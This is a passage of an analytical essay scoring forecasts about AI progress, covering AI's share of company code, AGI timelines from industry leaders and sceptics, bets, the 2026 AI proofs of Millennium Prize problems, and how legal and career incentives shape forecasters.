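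Statements by Anthropic's staff in interviews and posts were less reliable than the published counts. In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he called his forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that he meant many teams, not all. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says that its leaders' higher figures include scripts and experimental code, and that its own count leaves out some of Claude's work.

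Outside Anthropic, the forecast was clearly wrong at the deadline. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers 30 million changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, estimates that AI was writing 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* dates that figure to the end of 2024, so the share would have had to triple within about nine months for the forecast to come true.

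DX (2025), a company that studies programmers' productivity, put AI's share of code at 22% in late 2025. In DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), estimates by developers at more than 400 companies averaged 51.9% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% in the first. DX interprets these estimates as the share of work developers hand to AI, not as a count of lines. Google's figure covers only its own new code, and EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

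| Whose code, measured how | Around the deadline | Latest figure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, merged lines | About 50% | Over 80% in May 2026 | At least 8 months |
| Anthropic, "contributions" | Unknown, perhaps near 90% | Over 90% in September 2026 | 12 months at most |
| Google, new code | 50% | 75% in April 2026 | Still open in April |
| Over 400 companies, developers' estimates | 22% | 52% in spring 2026 | Still open in spring |

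Studies of commits, or saved code changes, find lower shares still. LeadDev (2026) cites an analysis of 623 million code changes that found AI had assisted with a quarter of commits. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found that only 4.13% of commits in critical open-source packages disclose any use of AI, though that is a minimum because many programmers don't mention it.

Other graders reached different verdicts. Soon after the deadline, The Information asked Claude itself to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an "F". Daring Fireball had expected to laugh at the forecast a year later, but its *Claim Chowder* (2026) said that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had mostly just oversimplified.

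Even at Anthropic, an AI that writes 90% of the code does far less than 90% of the work. Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). Leading here means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. METR (2026) estimated a productivity gain of roughly 2.3 to 2.9 times from the growth in Anthropic's code. It warned that the true gain could be smaller, because AI tends to write longer code and people now use it for work they wouldn't have bothered with before.

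### Agents at work in 2025

In January 2025 Altman wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself. The first half of the forecast came true on time if giving whole programming tasks to an agent counts as joining the workforce. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both came out in 2025, and many companies were using them by the end of the year.

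The second half is about impact, which probably came later than predicted. Anthropic's code per engineer began to rise in 2025, but an AI company isn't typical. At the companies DX surveyed, developers still wrote most of the code themselves at the end of 2025, and AI's share didn't pass half until the following spring. That suggests a delay of about half a year in programming. There is little evidence either way for most other kinds of office work.

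Some well-informed people were too pessimistic about agents. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade before agents worked well enough to employ. By January 2026 he reported that agents were now writing about 80% of his own code. His forecast remains open, because it was about agents doing the work of employees in general.

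Altman made a bolder forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, writing that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can come up with new insights. AI made mathematical discoveries in 2026, so that forecast came true. In October 2025 he set OpenAI a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. He didn't define what an intern would be able to do, so an outsider can't say whether OpenAI met the goal.

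Hassabis makes fewer short-term promises. In January 2025 he hoped that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he also runs, would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. A year later he moved the date to the end of 2026. Such delays are typical of drug development, since a company must make a drug, test its safety and get permission before it can start a trial.

### Musk's dates for AI smarter than anyone

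Musk has repeatedly forecast when AI will be smarter than any human. He hasn't defined this, but it would ordinarily mean that AI beats the best person at every kind of mental work. No system had done that by early December 2026. In late November, Legg still spoke of AI meeting a much lower standard as a future event.

| Date said | Forecast | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years | July 2025 | 16 months late, still open |
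| May 2022 | Would be surprised not to have AGI by 2029 | 2029 | Not yet due |
| March 2024 | "Probably" smarter than any single human next year | End of 2025 | 11 months late, still open |
| December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | 11 months late, still open |
| January 2026 | Perhaps by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 | End of 2027 | Not yet due |

The two forecasts for the end of 2025 should count as one miss, since the second mostly repeats the first. Words such as "probably" also show that he allowed for some chance of being wrong. If he meant 70%, his Brier score for that miss would be 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

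His forecasts of superhuman AI have held up much better than his forecasts of self-driving cars. In a little over nine years, his date for full autonomy moved back by eight. Between July 2020 and January 2026, a period of five and a half years, his date for superhuman AI moved back by at most two and a half. By his own forecasts, superhuman AI did get closer, even if he expected it too soon.

### Forecasts of AGI that are not yet due

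In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. That was about right, though he left plenty of room for interpretation. In 2026 he told Patel that the technology had progressed roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, but that he might not have predicted the direction it took in programming.

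His larger forecasts, and those of his rivals, can't be graded yet. What can be checked is how far they have moved.

| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | Latest forecast | Change in date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | 2011: 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 | November 2026: 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | Almost none |
| Hassabis | May 2023: AGI in a few years, "maybe within a decade" | October 2026: two to three years | About 4 years earlier |
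| Amodei | March 2025: Nobel-level models in two to four years | February 2026: probably one to three years | Almost none |
| Altman | September 2024: superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | February 2026: early versions in a couple of years | Several years earlier |
| Musk | July 2020: less than five years | January 2026: no later than 2027 | Up to 2½ years later |

Legg's forecast is the most impressive. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, and he says he first settled on a date near 2028 around 2001. The AI researchers who answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey put high-level machine intelligence in 2061, more than thirty years later. Respondents to later surveys have given dates closer to Legg's, which has hardly changed. He also gave probabilities for three dates, which almost no other company leader has done.

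A stable forecast isn't necessarily accurate. The 65% figure, which Digg reported in November 2026, is provisional. It concerns "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. That may be a lower standard than the one Legg had in mind in 2011. If AI meets only the lower standard by 2028, people will disagree about whether he was right.

Hassabis defines AGI more strictly, as a system with the full range of human mental abilities. One test he has proposed is whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity. In January 2026 he gave about a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. By October he was "updating nearer and nearer", and The Free Press Journal reported that he estimated AGI was two to three years away.

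In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would become as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do any remote work a person can. The latest date he gave was four years away, in March 2029. Also in March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research worried that the company would be slow to admit it if that earlier date proved wrong.

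### The sceptics and their bets

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, are probably the best-known critics of the claim that language models are leading to human-level AI. As Brooks did with cars, they usually forecast that something won't happen soon.

| Sceptic and date | Forecast | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No text-trained model will learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | No date | Wrong within a year |
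| Marcus, April 2024 | AI won't be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Marcus, January 2025 | Agents will stay unreliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses | End of 2025 | Mostly correct |
| Marcus, January 2025 | AI companies' valuations could start to fall | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody sensible will build AI around today's kind of language model | January 2030 | Not yet due |

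LeCun's table example was a precise claim about what language models could do, and he said that even a "GPT-5000" would fail. ChatGPT could answer such questions by the end of 2022. He may still be right more broadly that text alone can't teach a machine enough about the physical world, but a language model could learn the answer to his example from text.

Marcus backed his 2024 forecast by offering to bet Musk $1 million. Musk didn't take the bet, which Marcus would have won. Marcus was also right to doubt that agents would be reliable in 2025, though programming was a larger exception than "very narrow" suggests. His warning about valuations was badly wrong, since both OpenAI and Anthropic were worth several times as much at the end of 2025 as at the start.

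Some sceptics did find people to take their bets. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get As on five of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of them. GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that March, nearly six years before the deadline.

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet that image generators would be able to draw five unusual scenes correctly by June 2025. He declared victory after three months, but withdrew the claim after readers disputed whether the pictures matched the descriptions. He won the bet in 2025, when a later model drew the scenes correctly.

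Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if it can't, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can. At those odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above about 91%.

Three of the tasks are very hard: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, and making Nobel-caliber discoveries. The other seven include following the plot of a new film and turning mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. Even if AI manages all seven, Brundage still needs one of the three hardest. The discoveries of 2026 give him a better chance than he seemed to have when he made the bet, but 91% still looks too high.

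### Were they closer than the carmakers?

Forecasts of AI capability have missed by fewer years than those of the six carmakers and ride-hailing companies, which typically promised something five years ahead and were at least five years late. Amodei's code forecast was probably about a year late inside Anthropic, and Musk's 2020 forecast is 16 months late so far. Altman's forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were on time or about half a year late.

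The AI leaders compare less well when delays are measured against the time each forecast allowed. Amodei's six months may have tripled to eighteen, while the carmakers' five years at least doubled, to ten or more. Much of the AI leaders' advantage comes from making short-range forecasts, and most of their long-range ones aren't due yet.

The executives also forecast best where they needed the least cooperation from others. Anthropic could give Claude to its own engineers on the day it was ready, but a carmaker needed approval from regulators, coverage from insurers and a car that almost never crashed. If Amodei's forecast covers all programmers, it is a forecast about deployment and, like most of the carmakers' promises, is still unresolved.

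Company heads see models months before the public does. This probably helps them forecast a few months ahead, but it doesn't seem to fully explain their better record. Two weeks after the launch of Claude Code, Amodei correctly predicted that AI would soon write most of Anthropic's code. But he expected the share to reach 90% in three to six months. Redwood Research, from outside the company, estimated 9 to 15 months, which was closer but may still have been slightly too short. In the autumn of 2025, Amodei also overstated the share at the time, a figure he could have looked up.

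Private knowledge explains even less of the long-range forecasts. Legg chose his date long before any of today's models existed, mainly by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues also extrapolated trends in 2019, and expected models to earn billions of dollars and help with programming within five years. Both happened, although he gave this account afterwards. The carmakers had private knowledge from riding in their own prototypes, but the dates they predicted were still years too early.

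## What did the mathematics results of 2026 show about each group?

Executives, academics and forecasters have mostly answered different questions, so their forecasts are hard to compare. One exception is the question of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem. An AI executive, a leading mathematician, a panel of experts, superforecasters and Metaculus users all gave a view before the answer came in 2026.

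In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven famous unsolved problems and offered $1 million for each, with no time limit. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

### Two proofs in eleven weeks

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The prize problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a proof that the speed can grow this way. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inward and gets longer and thinner, spinning faster as it shrinks.

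A group of about 10,000 AI agents working at once found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. Another OpenAI model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

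On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) credits the company's Claude model with the solution.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to have read. But a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checking programs written by different people had accepted it.

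### What people had predicted

The LEAP panel's *Wave 2* (2025) has the largest set of forecasts, from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. It also quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, because panelists had cited them. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explained his own forecasts to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

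| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | Even chance by 2060 of an easier task, proving theorems worthy of top journals |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | Close to solving one, within a year to a year and a half |
| June 2025 | Clay Mathematics Institute's president | "Very far away" |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
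| August–September 2025 | LEAP superforecasters | About the same as the experts |
| About the end of 2025 | Mayland | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| June 2026 | 17 Metaculus forecasters | Median date of December 2035 |

LEAP's individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. But the experts, the superforecasters and the public had similar medians, so neither professional knowledge nor a record of accurate forecasting made much difference to the median forecast.

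The Metaculus date comes from a strictly worded question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In January 2025 the median forecast was December 2033, and over the next 17 months the forecasters moved it two years further away. There were so few forecasters that one or two changing their minds could have caused the shift.

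Metaculus forecasts look better on questions with more forecasters. On *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance that a human or machine would solve one in time. On *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, 225 forecasters gave a 40% chance. Multiplying the two gives about a 23% chance that AI would solve one before 2028, more than twice the LEAP experts' figure. This calculation is rough because an early solution might be more or less likely to come from AI than a late one.

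Metaculus users were also right not to expect an immediate solution. On the question *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 75 forecasters gave a 0.8% chance of this happening before July 2025.

### Was Hassabis right?

The year and a half Hassabis had given ended in July 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem was still open in June, according to *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a lecture by the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano. OpenAI's agents found their proof on 5 September, about 20 months after Hassabis spoke and two months after the latest date he had given. Later press reports identified Navier–Stokes as the problem he had in mind, so he also had the right one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems.

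A two-month delay is small for an eighteen-month forecast. The carmakers typically took at least twice as long as they had promised.

But Hassabis was talking about DeepMind's work with a team of mathematicians, and a rival got the result first, so his forecast about that project was wrong. He presumably based it mainly on the project's progress, so he may have been partly lucky that somebody else finished at about the time he had named.

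OpenAI's timing was also partly accidental. It began on 1 September, after hearing a false rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had actually solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Without the rumour, OpenAI might have started weeks or months later, and Hassabis's forecast would look a little less accurate.

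Hassabis gave the most useful forecast in the table for an outsider who wanted to know whether AI would soon solve such a problem and cared little which company did it. Murphy and colleagues had noted that most LEAP forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' warnings about superintelligence, and on this question Hassabis was much closer to the outcome than the LEAP panel.

Access to the newest models didn't always make forecasts more accurate. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* called the Riemann hypothesis "an unreasonable challenge" for Claude, which had tried to prove it and failed. Alpöge released his proof of the hypothesis 102 days later.

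OpenAI's staff don't seem to have expected their result either. They set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and on some easier ones, including a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI writes that the agents' solution to the Euler version "surprised us", and the company moved its agents to Navier–Stokes only after that. The easier result would probably not have surprised people who expected a Millennium proof that week.

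The Clay Mathematics Institute's president said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able "to say anything serious" about any of the problems. He gave no date, so nobody can calculate how far off he was, but 15 months isn't "very far away" on any ordinary reading. He knew the problems as well as anyone, but his forecast also depended on how fast AI was improving. In December 2026 his institute wrote of a new era of mathematics that "has come upon us so suddenly".

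### The two-year rule

Mayland's 2% for 2027 may end up with the best score, although it looks like the worst forecast in the table. Before forecasting, he checked what "solved" meant and concluded that LEAP's question depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute recognising a solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) requires that a proof appear in a refereed publication, that at least two years then pass, and that mathematicians around the world generally accept it. A "yes" by the end of 2027 would have required publication by the end of 2025, so Mayland put the chance close to zero.

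OpenAI and Alpöge both released their proofs online in the autumn of 2026, but the two-year waiting period starts only when the proofs appear in a qualifying publication. Even if it had started with OpenAI's announcement, it would last until September 2028. LEAP's question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve "no" if Mayland has read it correctly, even though AI had helped to solve two of the problems by November 2026.

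The Clay Mathematics Institute can change its rules at any time, but it doesn't seem inclined to. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, published on 4 December 2026, defends the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process".

If the proofs themselves count, the experts' 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and Mayland's 2% gets 0.96, both close to the worst possible. If only the institute's recognition counts, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0004, both close to perfect.

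The 2030 and 2040 forecasts also depend on the definition. The table gives the average Brier score over all three dates.

| When the question becomes true | LEAP experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, if the proofs count | 0.537 | 0.453 |
| 2028 to 2030, by recognition | 0.270 | 0.133 |
| 2031 to 2040, by recognition | 0.070 | 0.067 |
| After 2040, or never | 0.137 | 0.267 |

Mayland does better unless recognition comes after 2040, though in the third case the difference is negligible. Recognition after 2030 is quite possible, because the prize for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after the proof was published. His advantage is weak evidence about superforecasters in general, since their median for 2030 was 20.5% and the experts' was 20.4%.

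A reader who saw "10% by 2027" in a report on AI probably wanted to know what AI would be able to do, not how long a foundation would take to approve the result. If the question resolves "no", LEAP's experts will score extremely well with a forecast that misled that reader. Mayland's 2% would have misled readers even more without his explanation.

His 40% for 2030 is more informative. Recognition by the end of 2030 requires publication by the end of 2028, so he must have thought there was at least a 40% chance that somebody would publish an AI-assisted solution by then. The same reasoning doesn't work for the experts' 20%, because the median mixes forecasts of when AI would find a proof with forecasts of when the institute would accept one. Many of the experts with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, but anyone who applied it strictly could hardly have said 10% for 2027.

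LEAP counts a problem that AI "substantially assisted" in solving only if five specialists would agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. They may well agree about Navier–Stokes, but that isn't certain, because the proof relies heavily on earlier human work.

The strict Metaculus question could also stay open, because it is debatable whether the AI was "operating independently". OpenAI's researchers chose the problem, wrote the prompts and passed the most useful ideas from one group of agents to another. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

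### Why most forecasts were too low

Many of the LEAP panelists with low forecasts started from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). Counting from September 2025, that gives 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by the end of 2030 and 46% by the end of 2040.

The median expert forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. Up to 2030, these almost exactly matched the assumption that solutions would keep coming at the old rate and that AI would help with whichever came next. The match may be a coincidence, since panelists with high forecasts mostly ignored the base rate, but it shows how little acceleration from AI the median forecast implied.

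Mayland thought that one solution in 25 years was, if anything, too generous, because the problems had been around for roughly a century on average. The rate would then be one solution in about 700 problem-years, or a little under 1% a year for the remaining six combined. He didn't rely on this figure. Hassabis's statement influenced Mayland's forecast most, and Mayland spent some effort deciding whether Hassabis was "a serious person or not".

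A base rate is a good guide only while the process behind it stays the same. This one came from human mathematicians working alone or in small groups. There were already reasons to think that process was changing, such as the Olympiad gold medals of July 2025, but one mathematician on the panel objected that Olympiad problems take an afternoon and Millennium problems "can consume entire careers". Those times apply to people, whereas ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would put in about 100 years of continuous work. OpenAI's agents did at most roughly that much in under four days.

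Other panelists expected progress to require "entirely new architectures". The panelists with high forecasts thought that steady improvements to language models, combined with tools such as Lean, would be enough. OpenAI attributes its success to a more capable model and many cooperating agents, which is closer to what the panelists with high forecasts expected.

The sceptics had a stronger argument about creativity. One specialist on the panel wrote that AI could get new results by applying known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the first half of that claim quite well. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had worked out how to build a breakdown from an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Their method needed an outside force on the fluid that was too irregular for the prize problem, and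 the AI found a way to make the force smooth.

Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two men the heroes of the story. But they hadn't managed the last step themselves, so that step clearly wasn't very easy. The creativity argument is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis, since the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof".

Forecasters also had no trend to extrapolate, because a problem is either solved or unsolved, while benchmark scores climb over months or years. Scientific American recounts that Buckmaster and Alpöge worked with AI models for about a year and made slow progress until 15 August 2026, when they solved the Euler problem. Three weeks later, OpenAI had solved Navier–Stokes. Someone extrapolating from the pair's first eleven months would have expected very little progress.

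### How far mathematics can be generalised

Mathematics suits AI unusually well, as some LEAP panelists pointed out in 2025. A computer can check a proof, so a company can run thousands of attempts and throw away the failures without needing a laboratory, a patient or a regulator. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that most forecasters underestimated AI at work a computer can check, but much weaker evidence about work such as nursing or law.

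The two proofs also shouldn't count as two independent tests, because they came within eleven weeks of each other from rival companies whose models were improving at the same time.

In the same LEAP round, the median expert expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 1.6% of US sales of recently approved drugs in 2027 and 25% in 2040. One panelist noted that approval typically takes more than ten years and that no such drug seemed to have entered the last phase of trials. A model that reasons better may design a drug sooner, but doctors still have to test it in patients and wait for the results. Superforecasters expected 45% in 2040, so they aren't always more cautious than the experts.

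Mayland was also the superforecaster whose forecast for driverless taxis in 2027 was far below the median expert's. His mathematics forecast for 2030 was above the experts'. He compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because its abilities build up faster than people can use them. On both subjects, events so far have been more in line with his forecasts than with the experts', though two questions are far too few to show skill.

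Even in mathematics, a proof can exist long before people can use it. Buckmaster called the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him "the most horrendous I have ever read". The Clay Mathematics Institute expects that understanding the Riemann proof will be "arduous".

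## Which incentives and habits go with accuracy?

When they forecast a Millennium Prize solution, Hassabis had a project to promote, most of the LEAP panelists had nothing to sell, and Mayland had a score to protect. Incentives differ this much in most comparisons between executives, academics and forecasters, and they explain some of the errors. But the best experiments on forecasting are about method.

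### Why executives name early dates

A company head who names a date has aims besides accuracy, because the date can help to raise money, attract engineers and give staff a deadline. Suppose an executive thinks a project would normally take two years, but expects the team to finish in eighteen months if the announced target is one year. Announcing one year is then good management, even though the executive expects to miss the date by six months. Outsiders can't tell whether the announced date is a target or a forecast.

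In 2017, Musk was aiming for Tesla to build 5,000 cars a week. Factory staff suggested to him that the goal was unreasonable, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021). Investors sued over his statements and lost, because the law protects even aspirational goals if meaningful warnings come with them.

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company with commitments this large needs investors to expect rapid growth.

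But Anthropic's private planning seems to have erred in the other direction. Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company admits it has underestimated how much computing it would need. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $5 billion on computing under short-term deals, which cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Guessing too high would also be expensive, because the company would be paying for machines it didn't use, whereas giving a wrong date in an interview has no comparable financial cost.

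### What American law punishes

Since 1995 American law has given companies a "safe harbour" for forecasts. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5*, investors who sue a listed company over a forward-looking statement generally lose if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investors can't prove the speaker actually knew it was false.

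An executive speaking aloud can meet the first condition by saying that results may differ and pointing listeners to a written list of risks. The section creates no duty to update a forecast. It applies only to private lawsuits, so regulators can still act.

Investors sued Musk over statements he made about self-driving between 2019 and 2023. A district judge dismissed the case in September 2024. She found that most of the statements were protected as forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when made, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). The investors appealed.

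In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' case without relying on the safe harbour. The judges considered eight statements about when full autonomy would arrive and treated at least four as opinions. To win a claim over an opinion, investors generally have to show that the speaker didn't believe it or misled people by leaving out facts. The judges held that the investors hadn't adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved his dates. Tesla had told California's regulators that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement".

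The judges also decided that Musk's financial motive wasn't enough to suggest fraud. He had sold a large part of his available shares, but only after the bad news was out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter. They found that Tesla's repeated warnings about delays made fraud less likely.

The judges decided only whether the complaint alleged enough for the case to continue, not whether the forecasts were reasonable, and their decision sets no precedent. *9th Circuit Won’t Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they declined to rehear the case. Tesla has since asked another court to dismiss a newer suit that it says makes "nearly identical allegations", according to *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026). A separate case by car buyers rests on consumer law and concerns Tesla's claims about what its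 cars could do, rather than when they would be able to do it.

Securities law punishes dishonesty rather than error, so an executive who sincerely expects too much can say so year after year without breaking any rule. The law may even favour optimists, since sincere belief is a defence and an executive with more doubts would have to be more careful.

### Interviews and filings

A company selling shares to the public for the first time has less protection, because the safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* has the same exclusion for lawsuits under the 1933 law on share offerings, which can make a company liable for a misleading prospectus even if nobody meant to mislead. The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 is therefore a good example of how an AI company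 writes about the future when mistakes could be expensive.

Anthropic gives fewer numbers about the future in its prospectus than its chief executive, Amodei, does in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. The prospectus warning she quotes, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", includes no probability.

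Readers disagree about how frank the document is. Mills calls it unusually candid, and she counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business. They can both be right, because a complete list of risks protects a company even if it doesn't show which risks are likely.

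The passage on AI speeding up AI research changed quickly. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of the text:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold |
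| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and it had failed to notice an acceleration in the past |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

Executives rarely revise a public forecast twice in fifteen days. Fear of liability for leaving something out probably helped prompt these revisions, but new evidence may also have played a part, since METR published its outside assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November. Mowshowitz describes AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan, so the change was partly a confession and partly news that some investors would have welcomed.

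As Zinner points out, even the final version doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind, how large a speed-up it expects or when. Without those details, nobody will be able to score it. A filing is a better source for what has already happened than Amodei's interviews, which include inflated figures for Claude's share of the company's code. But the interviews contain forecasts that are much easier to grade.

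### What academics gain and risk

Academics want citations, and surprising results attract them. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy (2021) found that studies other researchers had tried and failed to replicate were cited more than those that had replicated. This is a correlation, and the studies were in psychology, economics and general science, not AI forecasting. Still, it fits the spread of Frey and Osborne's 47% figure, which was repeated much more widely than their warning that it did not estimate how many jobs machines would actually replace.

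A striking estimate is safer without a date, because critics can never say that its deadline has passed. Frey and Osborne could defend their 47% estimate five years later by comparing it to the decline of farming over a century. I doubt they left out the date for that reason.

Academics have the opposite incentive because they fear looking credulous. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen modelled forecasters who want an audience to think them well informed. If the audience takes forecasts at face value, these forecasters move theirs closer to the consensus, because a forecast far from it usually ends up far from the result. This stops working if the audience recognises what they are doing, and their forecasts become imprecise instead.

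That could explain why so many researchers' forecasts about AI and mathematics were too slow. But the AI researchers who forecast 2050 for the Putnam contest were answering a survey that didn't publish answers under their names, so their reputations were at little risk and they probably believed what they said. The fear may matter more for public remarks such as the one by the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, though nobody seems to have tested this.

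### What scoring rules leave out

A proper scoring rule makes reporting your true probabilities the best strategy if you want a good average score, but not if you want to come first. Suppose a hundred people enter a contest with ten unrelated questions, and all of them think the same answer to each question is 70% likely. If they are right about the odds and all say 70%, each has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and they all tie for first place.

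One entrant who says 100% each time has a worse expected score, 0.30, but beats everyone else if at least nine of the ten favoured answers are right. That gives the entrant about a 15% chance of winning alone, which is far better than a hundredth share of a tie. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's second model, forecasters in winner-take-all contests also exaggerate their differences from one another.

Scoring also rewards close reading of the rules. Mayland gave a 2% chance of a Millennium Prize solution by 2027, which was an excellent answer to the question as written but a poor guide to what AI could do. Platforms can reduce this problem by writing better questions, but a forecaster who spots a loophole still has a strong incentive to use it.

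Forecasters can also score well by copying. When a platform displays the current median, a newcomer who enters the same number will usually beat most people who worked out their own forecasts. On ForecastBench, hundreds of entrants would have scored better by repeating the price or forecast they had been given. But copying adds no information, so when two hundred people copy a median set by twenty, it looks better supported than it is.

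Finally, forecasters get no points for a forecast about 2040 until 2040, so they have little reason to spend time on it when they could earn points sooner on a question about next month. There is little evidence that this harms AI forecasts. In the Metaculus AI tournament that Prieto reviewed, forecasts were no less accurate on questions that took longer to resolve, but the longest ran for only a little over six years.

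### Gaining by standing out

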